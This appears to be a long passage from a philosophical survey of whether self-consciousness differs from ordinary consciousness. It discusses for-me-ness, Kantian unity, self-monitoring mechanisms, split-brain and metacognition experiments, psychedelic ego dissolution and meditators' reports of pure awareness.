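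A defender can answer that sentences get their meaning from people, whereas mental states have meaning of their own. This weakens the comparison, but it doesn't explain why a brain state couldn't represent itself unconsciously, just as other brain states represent the outside world unconsciously. Kriegel would have to specify a kind of self-representation that unconscious states can't have, and he could then face the same difficulty he raised for Zahavi's inner glow.

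The move from representing "itself" to representing "oneself" matters more for the relation between consciousness and self-consciousness. The sentence "This sentence has five words" represents itself but not its author. A perception of red that represents itself needn't represent the person who has it either. Kriegel says that conscious states also represent their subject in some implicit way, but that further claim needs its own argument. Without one, the theory shows at most that every experience includes awareness of that experience.

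### What makes experiences belong together

Kant's argument does concern the subject of experience. Suppose the driver sees the red light while she hears a song on the radio. If she were deaf and her passenger heard the song, there would still be an experience of the light and an experience of the song, but they would not belong to the same consciousness. In Kant's view, experiences belong to one consciousness only if a single subject can grasp them all as her own. He wrote that "the 'I think' must be able to accompany all my representations", because anything she could never think of as hers would be nothing to her. Strawson's version, in which a unified consciousness requires only the possibility of self-consciousness, comes from this passage.

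The argument requires only that the driver be *able* to think "I see this and hear that", so it doesn't show that she is aware of herself while she watches the light. It fits Schear's account of an ever-present ability better than Zahavi's of an ever-present awareness. The argument is also compatible with almost any mechanism, because Kant drew no conclusion about what minds are made of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness*, he thought that many components working together might achieve a unified consciousness.

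But the ability Kant requires is demanding. To think of an experience as hers, the driver apparently has to distinguish her seeing red from the light being red, which takes some conception of a world that exists whether or not she perceives it. The philosopher Tim Bayne objects that infants and many animals lack such concepts, and it is hard to believe that a baby's experiences of milk and warmth don't belong together.

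One could reply that a simpler self-awareness, without concepts, is enough to unify experience. Rowlands (2016), in *Are Animals Persons*, argues that there is little evidence that animals have reflective self-awareness, but very good reason to think they have another kind, which can unify a mental life. If he is right, Bayne's objection affects only the version of Kant's argument that requires concepts. But simple self-awareness usually means feeling one's body or perceiving where things are relative to oneself. Anscombe's anaesthetised amnesiac in the sensory deprivation tank can do neither, and her thoughts could presumably still belong to one consciousness. Requiring bodily or spatial awareness therefore excludes the amnesiac, just as requiring concepts excludes the baby. Awareness of a thought as it occurs might cover both, but that is for-me-ness again, and Kant was arguing for something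 richer.

The philosopher Susan Hurley raised a different objection, to the idea that thoughts about oneself unify consciousness. Suppose that the driver thinks "I see the light and I hear the song." This thought can bring the seeing and the hearing together only if it belongs to the same consciousness as they do. A further thought about all three would have to belong there too. Hurley called such thoughts "just more contents", because they need unifying as much as any other experience. The objection seems decisive against that idea, but it doesn't refute Strawson's weaker claim, since being able to think of one's experiences as one's own might always accompany unity without producing it.

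Hurley proposed that the unity of consciousness depends on something outside its contents. To show how puzzling unity is, Hurley (1994), in *Unity and Objectivity*, discusses patients whose two brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Justine Sergent showed one numeral to each hemisphere simultaneously. When she asked whether the two numerals were the same or different, the patients did no better than chance. When she asked them to press a lever on the side of the higher number, they found it very easy and were highly accurate. In a third experiment they could also indicate, well above chance, that two numbers were equal, yet an hour later they still failed at "same or different". These results are odd because a number that is higher than another can't be the same number.

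Sergent suggested that the hemispheres share information about quantity but not about which numerals they have seen. She made no claim about consciousness, and the shared information may be unconscious. But Hurley saw that Sergent's results raise the possibility that a consciousness could be partly unified, with some experiences shared and others separate. Thoughts containing "I" would not show how many subjects there were in such a case. If each hemisphere supported the thought "I see a number", the two thoughts would be alike whether they belonged to one consciousness or two.

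### Reflection as an addition or a transformation

Some philosophers in the Kantian tradition go further and claim that the ability to reflect changes what it is to see and to want. Boyle (2012), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, calls the view he opposes additive. An additive theorist first explains perception and desire without mentioning reflection, as one might for a dog, and then adds a separate capacity to monitor and regulate beliefs and desires. Newen and Montemayor's theory seems to be additive, because it adds metacognition to an alertness that mice already have.

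Boyle argues that additive theories inherit two problems from Descartes' division between mind and body. One is how reason and desire could interact in the right way if they are independent. A thirsty person can treat her thirst as a reason to stop for water, and can also decide that it isn't a good enough reason. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard says that a self-conscious person experiences a desire as a proposal she has to decide on. If desires were only forces that push an animal around, it is unclear how reason could weigh them instead of just pushing back.

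The other problem Boyle raises is more serious for an account of self-consciousness. If the reasoning part of a person oversees an animal that sees and wants things, what entitles her to call that animal "I" rather than "it"? A farmer can monitor a cow's thirst and regulate how much it drinks without thinking that she herself is thirsty. Even if monitoring gave her complete knowledge of the thirst, it would still be the cow's. The man with the photograph similarly knew something true of himself without knowing that it was true of him.

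On Boyle's alternative, which he calls transformative, a rational animal's perceptions and desires are from the beginning those of someone who can ask whether they are good reasons to believe or act, so there is no separate animal mind that reason is added to. Learning to read is a rough analogy. It changes how a person sees print, so a literate adult can't look at a stop sign and see only shapes. The transformative view holds that the ability to reflect similarly changes all of perception and desire. A driver's sight of a red light would then differ in kind from a dog's, even when she isn't thinking about herself.

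Boyle's view gives the strongest sense in which self-consciousness could be superior to ordinary consciousness. He holds that a person has a different kind of mind from a dog's, and that it is a mistake to ask what must be added to an animal's consciousness to make it self-conscious. On an additive view, by contrast, a person has what a dog has and something more.

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflection makes so much difference. A dog that sees its ball roll behind the sofa stops looking under the table, so it can revise its expectations in light of evidence without reflecting on them. Kornblith also asks how second-order beliefs, which are only more beliefs, could help if first-order beliefs didn't already respond to reasons. Shoemaker limits his claim to cases in which someone sets out to investigate what to believe. This limit is sensible, but a capacity that people use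 in some investigations gives less support to the claim that reflection transforms every perception.

*Transformative Theories of Rationality*, whose abstract is posted by Washington University in St. Louis, makes a sharper objection. It argues that transformative theories confuse using a perception as a source of knowledge with reflecting on that perception. It also argues that if animals don't perceive in precisely the sense in which people do, they don't perceive at all. If a driver and a dog both stop when a ball rolls into the road, the simplest explanation is that they both saw it. Boyle could say that perception is a general kind with several forms, as breathing with gills and breathing with lungs are both breathing. But then he has to show that human perception is a different form and not just the same form with more uses. The Unity Problem doesn't show this by itself. It shows that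 monitoring isn't enough for self-consciousness, but an additive theorist could respond by adding something better.

### Whether the thin kind is what others deny

All conscious animals have the thin self-consciousness that Zahavi and Kriegel defend, but only rational animals have the capacity that Boyle describes.

*Against an Epistemic Argument for Mineness* summarises the philosopher Marie Guillot's distinction between *for-me-ness* (awareness of one's experience), *me-ness* (awareness of oneself) and *mineness* (awareness of the experience as one's own). In these terms, Zahavi and Kriegel's minimum requires only for-me-ness, though they are willing to call it "mineness" too. Psychologists often mean something else by "self-consciousness". Ren (2026) explains in *Phenomenological reduction and quantitative psychology* that their questionnaires treat it as a lasting tendency to attend to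 oneself, either to one's private thoughts and feelings or to the impression one makes on others. Someone with a very low score would still have for-me-ness, so questionnaire findings are not evidence for or against the phenomenologists' view.

The dispute with Metzinger is partly about words. Zahavi and Kriegel can accept his idea of a world experienced without a conscious self-model, because for-me-ness isn't a model of the organism or any other content of experience. They would add that the world must still appear to the creature, whereas Metzinger requires only that the experience occur in it. Whether these two requirements really differ depends on the comparison with blindsight.

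The view does conflict with James's idea of sciousness, a stream of thought that is aware of its objects but not of itself. It also conflicts with Dretske, who thinks that in experience people are aware of the world and not of their experience, and with Schear, who accepts an ability where Zahavi claims an actual awareness. These are real disagreements about what experience is like, but they mostly concern awareness of experience, which the man who didn't recognise himself in the photograph had. He failed to recognise himself as himself, and Zahavi and Kriegel explicitly exclude that kind of recognition from for-me-ness.

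Defenders of this view think that people base their thoughts about themselves on for-me-ness. One account of how they do this starts from the fact that some sources of information are about only one person. If people can remember from the inside only what happened to them, someone with such a memory can think "I was there" without checking who it was. Introspection works similarly, so she can move from an experience to a thought about herself without recognising anybody. This explains why the thought is so reliable, but not how she comes to have the idea of herself that she uses in thinking it. A smoke alarm also gets its information from only one house, yet it has no idea of itself. A creature with for-me-ness still needs some way of representing itself as itself, and the phenomenological and self-representational arguments don't show that ordinary consciousness can supply one.

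## The view that self-consciousness is a capacity of its own

Musholt (2013), in *A Philosophical Perspective on the Relation between Cortical Midline Structures*, distinguishes "being a self", which means having a point of view, from being aware of being a self, which means representing that point of view as one's own. She accepts that every conscious experience comes from some point of view. But the things a person sees already appear at a certain distance and in a certain direction from them, so their brain doesn't have to represent the person as well, and doing so all the time would waste effort. People need to represent their own perspective only when they want to compare it with someone else's, for example to deceive or cooperate with them. Musholt concludes that awareness of being a self requires concepts and an awareness of other minds.

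This distinction lets someone accept most of what phenomenologists say about ordinary experience and still hold that reflective self-consciousness needs a mechanism of its own. Musholt herself thinks that being a self is largely what phenomenologists call pre-reflective self-awareness, and that the difference is mostly one of terminology. Her distinction doesn't show that the extra mechanism exists, since a person might think about herself with the same general ability she uses to think about traffic. To show that it does, we need a theory of how people come to have thoughts such as "I believe", "I want" or "I did it because".

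A 1966 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter is a useful test of such theories. They gave volunteers a pill that did nothing, but told some of them that it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing and butterflies in the stomach. Those volunteers put up with stronger electric shocks than the others did, presumably because they blamed the pill for the physical effects of fear. Most of them denied that the pill had made any difference. Suppose one of them, Ruth, says she carried on because the shocks were bearable. She may be right that she found them bearable, but she doesn't know why.

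### A monitor that copies beliefs

Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, propose a dedicated mechanism for finding out about one's own mental states. They picture beliefs as representations in a store, though the store need not be a single place in the brain. When Ruth believes that the shock is bearable, the monitoring mechanism copies this belief, puts the copy into the frame "I believe that ..." and returns the result to the same store. She now also believes that she believes it. Similar copying gives her beliefs about her desires, intentions and imaginings. The mechanism requires no understanding of psychology, and Nichols and Stich think it would be trivial to build. They suppose it is innate and works from an early age.

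They distinguish detecting a mental state from reasoning about it. Ruth uses the monitor to detect that she finds the shock bearable. To explain why she carried on, she has to reason about causes, using the same knowledge of minds that she would use to explain a stranger's behaviour. That knowledge doesn't include the fact that people can mistake their own fear for the effect of a pill, so she would probably make the same mistake about another volunteer. The belief that the pill was helping her was never in the store for the monitor to copy, so the monitor hasn't failed.

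Nichols and Stich argue for the monitor partly by arguing against the obvious alternative, that people work out their own mental states using their general knowledge of minds. If people could apply that knowledge only to their own behaviour, they would know their own feelings no better than an observer does. But people can say what they are thinking while sitting still, and psychologists have found ways to check these reports. In one study, volunteers had to say whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. They reported running through a stretch of the alphabet in their heads, and the more letters they reported, the longer they had taken to respond. If a person's knowledge of minds can instead draw directly on her store of beliefs, it isn't needed, because the answer can simply be copied from that store.

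If the monitor is separate from the understanding of other minds, either should be able to fail without the other. Nichols and Stich think that autism damages the understanding of other minds and spares the monitor. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt and his colleagues gave beepers to three adults with Asperger's syndrome and asked them to write down what they were experiencing whenever the beeper sounded. Two reported mental images, such as one man's image of a key turning in a lock as he tried to work out why it didn't work. The third reported nothing at the beeps but could discuss his current experience in interviews. Nichols and Stich find the opposite pattern in some people with schizophrenia, who feel that an outside force controls their movements or removes their thoughts. Patients with these symptoms did quite well on questions about other people's minds.

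This is thin evidence for a double dissociation. All three of Hurlburt's autistic volunteers could pass simple tests of understanding other minds, so their reports can't show what happens when that understanding is missing. The schizophrenic symptoms don't fit a broken monitor very well either. One patient said that he had been thinking about his mother when a "phrenological vacuum extractor" sucked the thoughts out of his mind. He apparently knew what he had been thinking and that he had been thinking it, which is the knowledge the monitor is supposed to provide. He had lost the sense of being in charge of his thoughts, and a mechanism that copies beliefs into a frame doesn't explain that sense.

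The frame is also a problem. "I" appears in Ruth's thought because the frame contains it, and the thought is always about the right person because the mechanism copies only from her own store. A smoke alarm also responds only to its own house, and it isn't self-conscious. Nichols and Stich allow that a small child's outputs may not yet mean "I believe", because she can't draw any conclusions from them until she knows more about minds. They are happy to replace "believe" with a made-up term, "bel", for this early period. But the same presumably applies to "I". If so, the monitor supplies raw material, and the child becomes self-conscious only when she can use it with an understanding that she also applies to other people.

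Nichols and Stich are least definite about seeing and feeling, the cases that matter most for the comparison with ordinary consciousness. They tentatively propose further monitors that take in perceptions and produce beliefs such as "I see rocks". They doubt that a perception can be put entirely into a sentence, so these monitors couldn't simply copy it into a belief. They admit they have no idea how such a monitor would work.

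### Mindreading turned on oneself

Peter Carruthers, whose former theory of consciousness relied on the mindreading system, denies that there is any monitor for beliefs and desires. In *How we know our own minds* (2009), he argues that people know their own attitudes by applying to themselves the ability they use to understand others. In a later summary, *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), he calls this account the interpretive sensory-access theory.

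On this theory the mindreading system has no access to the store of beliefs. It takes in sensory information, which in Ruth's own case includes bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech as well as what she sees and hears. It produces judgements about what someone, possibly Ruth herself, thinks or wants. She can therefore introspect the pain of the shock, but she has to interpret herself to know that she has decided to carry on. This interpretation is so fast and unconscious that it seems to her that she simply knows.

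Nichols and Stich complained that theorists who gave people some extra source of information about themselves never made clear what it was. One of these theorists, Alison Gopnik, had called it "the Cartesian buzz". Carruthers can point to inner speech, which accounts well for the alphabet experiment, since anyone who silently runs through L, M, N, O, P has in a sense heard herself do it. People with inner speech would therefore not need others to observe their behaviour and tell them what they were thinking.

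Ruth's mistake doesn't decide between the theories, because Nichols and Stich can explain any error about the *causes* of behaviour as bad reasoning. Carruthers needs cases where people are wrong about the attitudes themselves, and he thinks they often are. The best-known case comes from Michael Gazzaniga's work with patients who had the same operation as Sergent's. When the word "walk" was shown only to the right hemisphere, one patient stood up. The experimenter asked why, and he said he was going to get a Coke. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the word. He seems to have attributed to himself an intention that fit his behaviour, without any feeling that he was guessing.

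A defender of the monitor can reply that the man may have formed the intention as soon as he looked for a reason. In that case he really did want a Coke by the time he said so, and was wrong only about why he had got out of his chair. Errors about present attitudes are hard to detect, because the experimenter needs an independent way of finding out what the attitude is. Nichols and Stich also allow the mindreading system to produce its own "I believe" thoughts, and they leave open which thought prevails when it conflicts with the monitor's. Their theory is therefore nearly impossible to refute by collecting mistakes, because they can always attribute a mistake to mindreading.

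Carruthers's theory is easier to test by looking for evidence against it. If people could reliably report thoughts that came with no words, images, feelings or telltale behaviour, the mindreading system would have had nothing to interpret. Some people in Hurlburt's studies do report "unsymbolized thinking", a definite thought without words or pictures. Carruthers disputes this evidence. A woman standing in front of a shelf of cereal and feeling undecided could easily infer that she was wondering which box to buy, perhaps without noticing the inference. To rule this out, researchers would have to know what she was thinking without relying on her report or her surroundings, which nobody can yet do well.

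A further distinction of Musholt's softens the apparent conflict between the theory and the idea that people know their own minds in a special way. A person can tell that her legs are crossed by feeling them or by looking in a mirror. The judgement is the same, but she has to identify somebody as herself only when she uses the mirror, because the feeling could not have come from anyone else's legs. Musholt calls the first way thinking of oneself "as subject" and the second thinking of oneself "as object". Ruth's inner speech is like the feeling of crossed legs, since she hears nobody's inner speech but her own. So even if Carruthers is right that she must work out what she thinks, she may never have to work out that the thoughts are hers.

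Carruthers's account doesn't close the gap that Newen and Montemayor left, because the mindreading system still has to represent its conclusion so that Ruth takes it to be about herself. The account does explain how she arrives at the rest of the thought. It also makes self-consciousness a capacity of its own only in comparison with seeing and hearing, because Ruth uses the same system to understand her own mind and other people's.

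### Testing one system against two

Studies of autism and distraction can test whether people use the same mechanism to understand their own minds and other people's. In *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues (2020) compared 25 autistic children and adolescents with 25 others of similar age and IQ. On each trial, participants picked the lighter of two blue patches or the patch with more pixels. In one version, they then answered the question "Are you confident?" In the other, they weren't asked about their own minds but chose between a high-risk and a low-risk symbol, a method researchers use with monkeys. In both versions, they won or lost points accordingly.

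People who see the patches poorly have less reason to be confident, so the researchers used a measure that accounted for this. They calculated how well each participant could tell the patches apart (d′) and how well she would have needed to tell them apart for her confidence to separate her right answers from her wrong ones as well as it did (meta-d′). The ratio meta-d′/d′ is 1 if her confidence makes full use of what she saw and lower if it uses only part of it. The autistic group had a lower ratio on the confidence question but not on the bets. The difference between the two versions only just reached statistical significance.

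The second experiment is better evidence because it doesn't depend on who has a diagnosis. It tested 160 adults in four groups of 40. Half of them did the patch task while listening to short phrases and choosing which of two words, such as "uneasy" or "provoked", fitted the speaker's state of mind. Average meta-d′ fell from 1.76 without the phrases to 1.13 with them on the confidence question, but hardly changed on the bets, going from 1.38 to 1.33. Any distraction might have caused the drop, so Nicholson and colleagues added two groups who judged only whether the speaker was male or female, one of which heard sentences with the words in reverse order. They concluded that judging one's own confidence uses the same resources as judging other people's states of mind.

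Other results are less clear. In the same experiments, people's confidence scores were only weakly related to their scores on one test of mindreading, and not detectably related to their scores on another. In *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019) found that students and members of the public with more autistic traits were worse at judging their own accuracy. But adults diagnosed with autism judged theirs as well as a comparison group did, though they took longer. They may reach the same answer by a slower route, which would fit Carruthers's view, or autism may leave self-knowledge intact and slow people down for other reasons.

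A defender of the monitor could accept all of these results. Nichols and Stich's mechanism turns "this patch is lighter" into "I believe that this patch is lighter". They did not propose it to explain how Ruth judges how likely she is to be right, and she may well need general knowledge of minds for that. Nicholson and colleagues also note that two separate systems could draw on one set of concepts. If so, a task that occupies the concept of being unsure would disturb self-knowledge even if the monitor were separate. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that people can know their own confidence without mindreading, but weaker evidence about how they know their simple beliefs. A fairer test would ask people to report what they believe or want, rather than how sure they are, while they are working out what someone else is thinking.

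### Reliving one's own past

Endel Tulving based his case for a separate capacity on memory. That evening Ruth may remember the laboratory, the taste of the pill and telling the experimenter to stop. Years later she may know that she took part, as she knows that Paris is in France, but be unable to recall any of it. Tulving called reliving the afternoon autonoetic and merely knowing about it noetic. He thought these were different kinds of consciousness, belonging to different memory systems.

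The system for reliving turns traces of a past event into an experience of being there again, with the sense that the event happened to oneself. Tulving expected that a person who lost this system would keep her general knowledge, including facts about her own life, but would find it hard to imagine her personal future. He had in mind patients such as K.C., who could not relive a single episode from his past. He didn't expect anyone to lose general knowledge and still be able to relive events, because he thought that reliving depends on knowing. His view is therefore open to the usual objection to one-way dissociations, that reliving may simply be harder than knowing.

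Tulving asked people who recognised a word from a list whether they *remembered* seeing it or just *knew* that it had been there. He took the two answers to reflect two kinds of awareness. But if "remember" only means a strong memory and "know" a weaker one, a single scale of strength should predict all the answers, and there would be no reason to posit two kinds. Psychologists still argue about whether a single scale can predict them all.

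Reliving the experiment wouldn't help Ruth explain her courage, because she never experienced the pill as the reason for it. Even a vivid memory would only make her more convinced of her own story. Tulving's capacity gives people a past that feels like theirs, but it doesn't give them an accurate account of their own minds. Nichols and Stich's monitor could work in someone who had no such past. Whether self-consciousness has its own mechanism may therefore depend on which capacity is meant.

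### Availability and self-monitoring

In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Lau and Kouider think that the word "consciousness" covers two kinds of processing. In the first, global availability, the brain selects one piece of information and shares it. This is also one of Metzinger's conditions. In the second, *self-monitoring*, the brain uses information about its own processing to estimate how that processing is going, which can produce a feeling of certainty or a sense of having made an error. They also count knowing where one's limbs are and knowing whether one knows something as self-monitoring.

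They claim that each can occur without the other. Ruth's answer is probably a case of availability without accurate self-monitoring, because the shocks, her decision and her explanation are all available to her, yet she is sure of an explanation that is false. One might object that inaccurate monitoring is still monitoring, so her case doesn't show that availability can occur without self-monitoring. To show that, researchers would need someone who could describe what she saw but had no sense, right or wrong, of how reliable she was.

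The opposite case is easier to find. Skilled typists slow down for a moment after hitting a wrong key. When the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump secretly corrected some of the typists' errors on the screen, the typists tended to take credit for the correct word, but their fingers still slowed down. Some process was tracking their mistakes without their awareness. If such tracking turned out to occur only when people could also report the error, the case for separating the two processes would largely fail.

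Information can also affect a choice without affecting either process. In an experiment that Dehaene and colleagues describe, bright moving dots shown to one eye hid paler moving dots shown to the other. The hidden dots made people better at judging the direction of the next display if it moved the same way, but didn't change how sure they were of their answers. Ruth's pill similarly changed what she did without changing her estimate of herself.

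Dehaene and colleagues call the two processes dimensions of processing that can vary independently, but they don't claim that the two occupy different parts of the brain. Both depend on the prefrontal cortex. Self-monitoring, as they use the term, also covers much more than self-consciousness. When a typist's fingers slow after an error, the error has been recorded, but it would be odd to say that her fingers, or whatever controls them, were aware of her as herself.

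### How the result becomes conscious

A critic can accept all of these mechanisms and still deny that self-consciousness is a capacity of its own. Nichols and Stich's monitor puts the belief "I believe that the shock is bearable" into the same store as the belief "the shock is bearable". Ruth has thousands of beliefs that she isn't thinking about, and both of these could be among them. If one of them becomes conscious, through attention or through the kind of sharing that Dehaene and colleagues describe, there is no reason to think that the belief about herself does so in a different way. The same is true of self-monitoring, since nobody can report its results until they become available in the way other information does. So Crick and Koch could grant that people have a special mechanism for *producing* knowledge of themselves and still insist that this knowledge becomes conscious by the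 same mechanism as everything else.

The best reply is that the view doesn't require a second way of making things conscious. The man with the photograph doesn't think of the boy as himself, and neither more attention to the picture nor wider sharing of it through his brain would give him that thought. Whatever would do so is part of what makes him self-conscious. If he lost whatever that is and kept everything else, he would still see photographs and feel the cold, but he couldn't think "I am cold". Similarly, face recognition can have its own machinery even though faces and vases become conscious in the same way.

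This seems a fair reply, but it means giving up the claim that self-consciousness is a different kind of experience, so it is compatible with Newen and Montemayor's view that there are only two kinds. The proposed mechanisms also meet the standard it sets only in part. A monitor meets it if the "I" in its frame means something to the person, and mindreading meets it if, among the minds it interprets, it can mark one as one's own.

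Tulving claimed more than this reply allows, since he thought that people are conscious of their own past in a different way. Testing that would require keeping the content of a memory the same and changing only how the person is aware of it. This is usually impossible, because reliving an afternoon brings back sights and sounds that merely knowing about it does not. The closest case may be a patient known as R.B., whom Stanley Klein and Shaun Nichols described in 2012. After a road accident he could recall detailed scenes from his life and knew that he was the person in them, but for a time they didn't feel like his memories. He compared one of them to a photograph of somebody else's holiday. He might have lost a way of being conscious, as Tulving would have said, or a piece of content that normally marks a memory as one's own.

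## Whether experience can occur without any sense of self

R.B. lost the feeling that his memories were his own, but he still knew who he was and could describe what had changed. Some people report a more radical loss, an experience with no sense of self at all. Most of these reports come from people who have taken certain drugs or meditated for many years.

If even one report of experience without any sense of self is accurate, every kind of self-consciousness is an addition to ordinary consciousness, since experience can occur without it. Metzinger's theory allows for such experience, but Damasio's theory and the usual phenomenological view don't. If no experience lacks a sense of self, some thin kind of self-consciousness is part of consciousness, or at least always accompanies it. Rosenthal's theory is harder to test with such reports because the thought it requires, such as "I am seeing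 a red light", is normally unconscious. A person could have that thought and still sincerely report no sense of self.

### Losing one part at a time

Millière asks of each kind of self-consciousness whether experience can occur without it. Thinking about oneself is the easiest kind to do without. He asks readers to solve an equation and then say whether they were thinking about themselves as they did it. He also cites a survey of 747 athletes, who scored an average of 3.92 out of 5 for loss of self-consciousness during their sport. The survey is weaker evidence than the equation because it asked about such things as worrying what others thought, and an athlete can stop worrying about that while still thinking about her own knee.

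People can apparently also lose the sense of where they are. In a flotation tank, a person lies in darkness and silence on salty water at skin temperature. One floater recalled that "there was only me", without knowing where. A deaf and blind woman said the same thing happened to her in the bath, where the whole world slowly vanished and she had no sense of being present anywhere. Her case is better evidence because a floater's eyes and ears still work.

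The sense of having a body can disappear in dreams. A small proportion of dreamers describe themselves as a point or a moving centre of awareness with no body. Some people who have out-of-body experiences while awake similarly describe themselves as "balls of light" or "points in space". In a recent study, only 10% to 30% of out-of-body experiences included seeing one's own body from outside, and Millière infers that most may involve no visual image of it. But people can feel a body that they don't see. In the same study, 59% of the patients with balance disorders who had out-of-body experiences also reported sensations such as dizziness or floating. Millière doubts that these sensations amount to awareness of a body. That seems right for dizziness but is less clear for floating.

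| Case | What seems to be missing | What apparently remains |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption in a sport | Thoughts about oneself | One's body and position |
| Flotation tank | One's location | Thoughts about oneself |
| Bodiless dream or out-of-body experience | One's body and its movements | A place from which things appear |
| Depersonalisation (feeling detached from oneself) | The feeling that one's body, sensations or emotions are one's own | The knowledge that they are |
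| Thought insertion (finding somebody else's thoughts in one's mind) | The feeling of producing a thought, and perhaps of its being one's own | Awareness of the thought |

The last column is more tentative because people who describe a loss rarely list what they have kept. Millière's table of fourteen conditions records only losses, and two thirds of its entries are question marks.

The absorbed athlete and the floater make a rough double dissociation, since she has a sense of location without thinking about herself, while he thinks about himself without a sense of location. This counts against any theory on which a single kind of self-consciousness supports all the others, including the proposal by Metzinger and the philosopher Jennifer Windt that a sense of location is the most basic kind. But it doesn't show that all kinds can be absent at once, because each could be absent at some time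 while at least one is always present.

### Ego dissolution

The best candidates for experience without a sense of self come from psychedelic drugs. Researchers use the term *ego dissolution* for a temporary loss of the sense of self and of the boundary between oneself and the world. *Ego-Dissolution and Psychedelics* (Nour, Evans and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used scale for it and tested the scale with an internet questionnaire. People rate eight statements from 0 to 100. *Classic Psychedelics and Human–Animal Relations*, a study that used the scale, lists "I lost all sense of ego" and three similar statements. The other four are about feeling at one with the universe, feeling united with others, feeling less important, and being less absorbed in one's own concerns. Someone who agreed completely with those four and rejected the rest would average 50 without reporting a loss of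 self, and an ordinary activity such as singing in a choir might produce those answers.

Later studies suggest that the scale measures more than one thing. *Phenomenological assessment of psychedelics induced experiences*, which covers a German translation of the scale, reports that only five of the eight statements clearly belonged together. In *Cross-validation of the ego dissolution scale*, Lynn, McDonald and colleagues (2023) gave 527 students a different scale, meant for everyday life, and found that losing oneself and feeling united with others were separate factors. A high score for ego dissolution therefore doesn't show that somebody had no sense of self.

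Experiments and clinical trials with known doses have the same problem of definition. *Psilocybin-Assisted Therapy in Psychiatry*, a 2026 review, associates ego dissolution with doses of at least 20 milligrams of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. But it describes ego dissolution as a weakening of the boundary between self and surroundings, which is much less than having no sense of self.

Millière relies mostly on evidence from users of 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic that lasts only 10 to 20 minutes when snorted. In an online survey of 515 users that he cites, 95% had lost their usual sense of space and 88% their usual awareness of where they were, though some may have had a strange sense of space instead of none. In individual reports, some people say that they could not think, had no body, were nowhere, and could not tell themselves apart from what they were sensing. Millière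 argues that such experiences plausibly lack all six of his forms of self-consciousness at once.

Complete loss of the sense of self seems to be uncommon even with 5-MeO-DMT. *Exploring 5-MeO-DMT as a pharmacological model for deconstructed consciousness* (2025) used interviews, questionnaires and recordings of brain activity to study people who took the drug in ceremonies, and found that self-experience disappeared completely only in the most extreme cases. In a clinical study by Ermakova and colleagues, people on high doses generally kept a sense of self, and only a few reported losing it entirely. A single genuine case would refute the claim that consciousness requires self-consciousness, but it is hard to establish that any of the few reported cases is genuine.

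Day and Zahavi (2026), in *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, examined this question using far more reports than Millière, who had quoted extracts from 19 concerning 5-MeO-DMT. They analyzed 411 first-person reports, 409 from a public online archive and two from books or articles. Day sorted the described changes into categories, partly Millière's, and Zahavi checked the sorting. About 54% of the reports described some kind of ego dissolution. People lost their location in space or time in 16% of reports, the sense of owning or controlling their body in 9%, and thoughts about themselves in 6%. In 13%, the sense of self became stronger or larger. One person felt like themselves for the first time in ages, and another seemed to be swimming in an ocean of self.

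The remaining 69 reports of interest, 17% of the total, describe the extreme cases. Day and Zahavi classify them as "radically minimal self-consciousness", in which people no longer know who, where or when they are and keep only for-me-ness, meaning that the experience still appears to them. Someone else could read the same reports as evidence of total selflessness, so their number doesn't support one interpretation over the other.

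Their arguments for the minimal reading vary in quality. The best is that almost nobody in the archive explained what they meant by "self" or "ego". The writer Michael Pollan is an exception. Millière and the philosopher Chris Letheby both cite his account of 5-MeO-DMT, in which his "I" was blasted to confetti, as evidence of a selfless experience. But Pollan's book describes the ego as an "inner neurotic who insists on running the mental show", and a person could lose that and still have much of their self. Pollan also recalls thinking "Is this what death feels like?", which seems to require some idea that something is happening to oneself.

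Day and Zahavi also ask how Pollan could have been terrified if the experience mattered to nobody. It mattered to Pollan, but this doesn't show that he was aware of himself at the time. A mouse's terror matters to the mouse, whether or not the mouse has any sense of itself. Millière points out that every experience has a subject, and that whether the subject is conscious of being one is a separate question.

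The dispute between Millière and Zahavi has turned out to be largely verbal. Day and Zahavi point out that Millière now accepts that every conscious state has for-me-ness, and objects only to calling it self-consciousness. Letheby disagrees with both, because he thinks most experiences have for-me-ness but some 5-MeO-DMT experiences don't. Day and Zahavi reply that for-me-ness is what distinguishes conscious states from unconscious ones, so looking for exceptions is misguided. If they are right, the survey's 411 reports could not count against their view. The reports can show how much of their sense of self people lose, but the claim that for-me-ness survives rests on the philosophical argument.

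### Pure awareness in meditation

Some experienced meditators describe being awake and aware without being aware of anything in particular. In *Minimal phenomenal experience*, Metzinger (2020) proposes starting the study of consciousness with these reports, because the simplest experience should be the easiest to explain. Crick and Koch also proposed starting with one kind of experience, but they chose vision.

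Metzinger and the neuroscientist Olaf Blanke had earlier described the simplest form of selfhood as identifying with one's body as a whole, being located in space and time, and having a weak, purely geometrical point of view. Metzinger's working hypothesis is that minimal phenomenal experience lacks all of these, along with any sense of time or space. He bases it on fourteen case studies and two classic descriptions, and in 2021 he and Alex Gamma published a questionnaire for collecting more such reports from meditators.

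Metzinger suggests that pure awareness is the brain's model of its own *tonic alertness*, which is roughly how awake it is from moment to moment. If so, the experience represents a fact about the meditator, though it doesn't seem to her to be about her, just as the boy in the photograph doesn't seem to the man to be him. This would explain how a brain could represent its owner in an experience that doesn't seem to belong to anyone. Such an experience may be less of a problem for phenomenologists than it first appears, because Metzinger also lists "self-luminosity" as one of its features. If that means awareness being aware of itself, as in the Indian comparison with a lamp, pure awareness could be an example of for-me-ness with nothing else in it.

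A state in which everything disappears is poor evidence about the self in particular. Reports of losing the sense of self while still perceiving the world are better evidence. Millière quotes a meditator with about 20,000 hours of practice who could reliably produce a state he described as "I'm not there basically, just world". Someone who had taken a drug recalled still perceiving the surroundings, but without the perceptions turning into anyone's needs, feelings or actions. These two reports fit Metzinger's idea of a world-model running alone better than pure awareness does.

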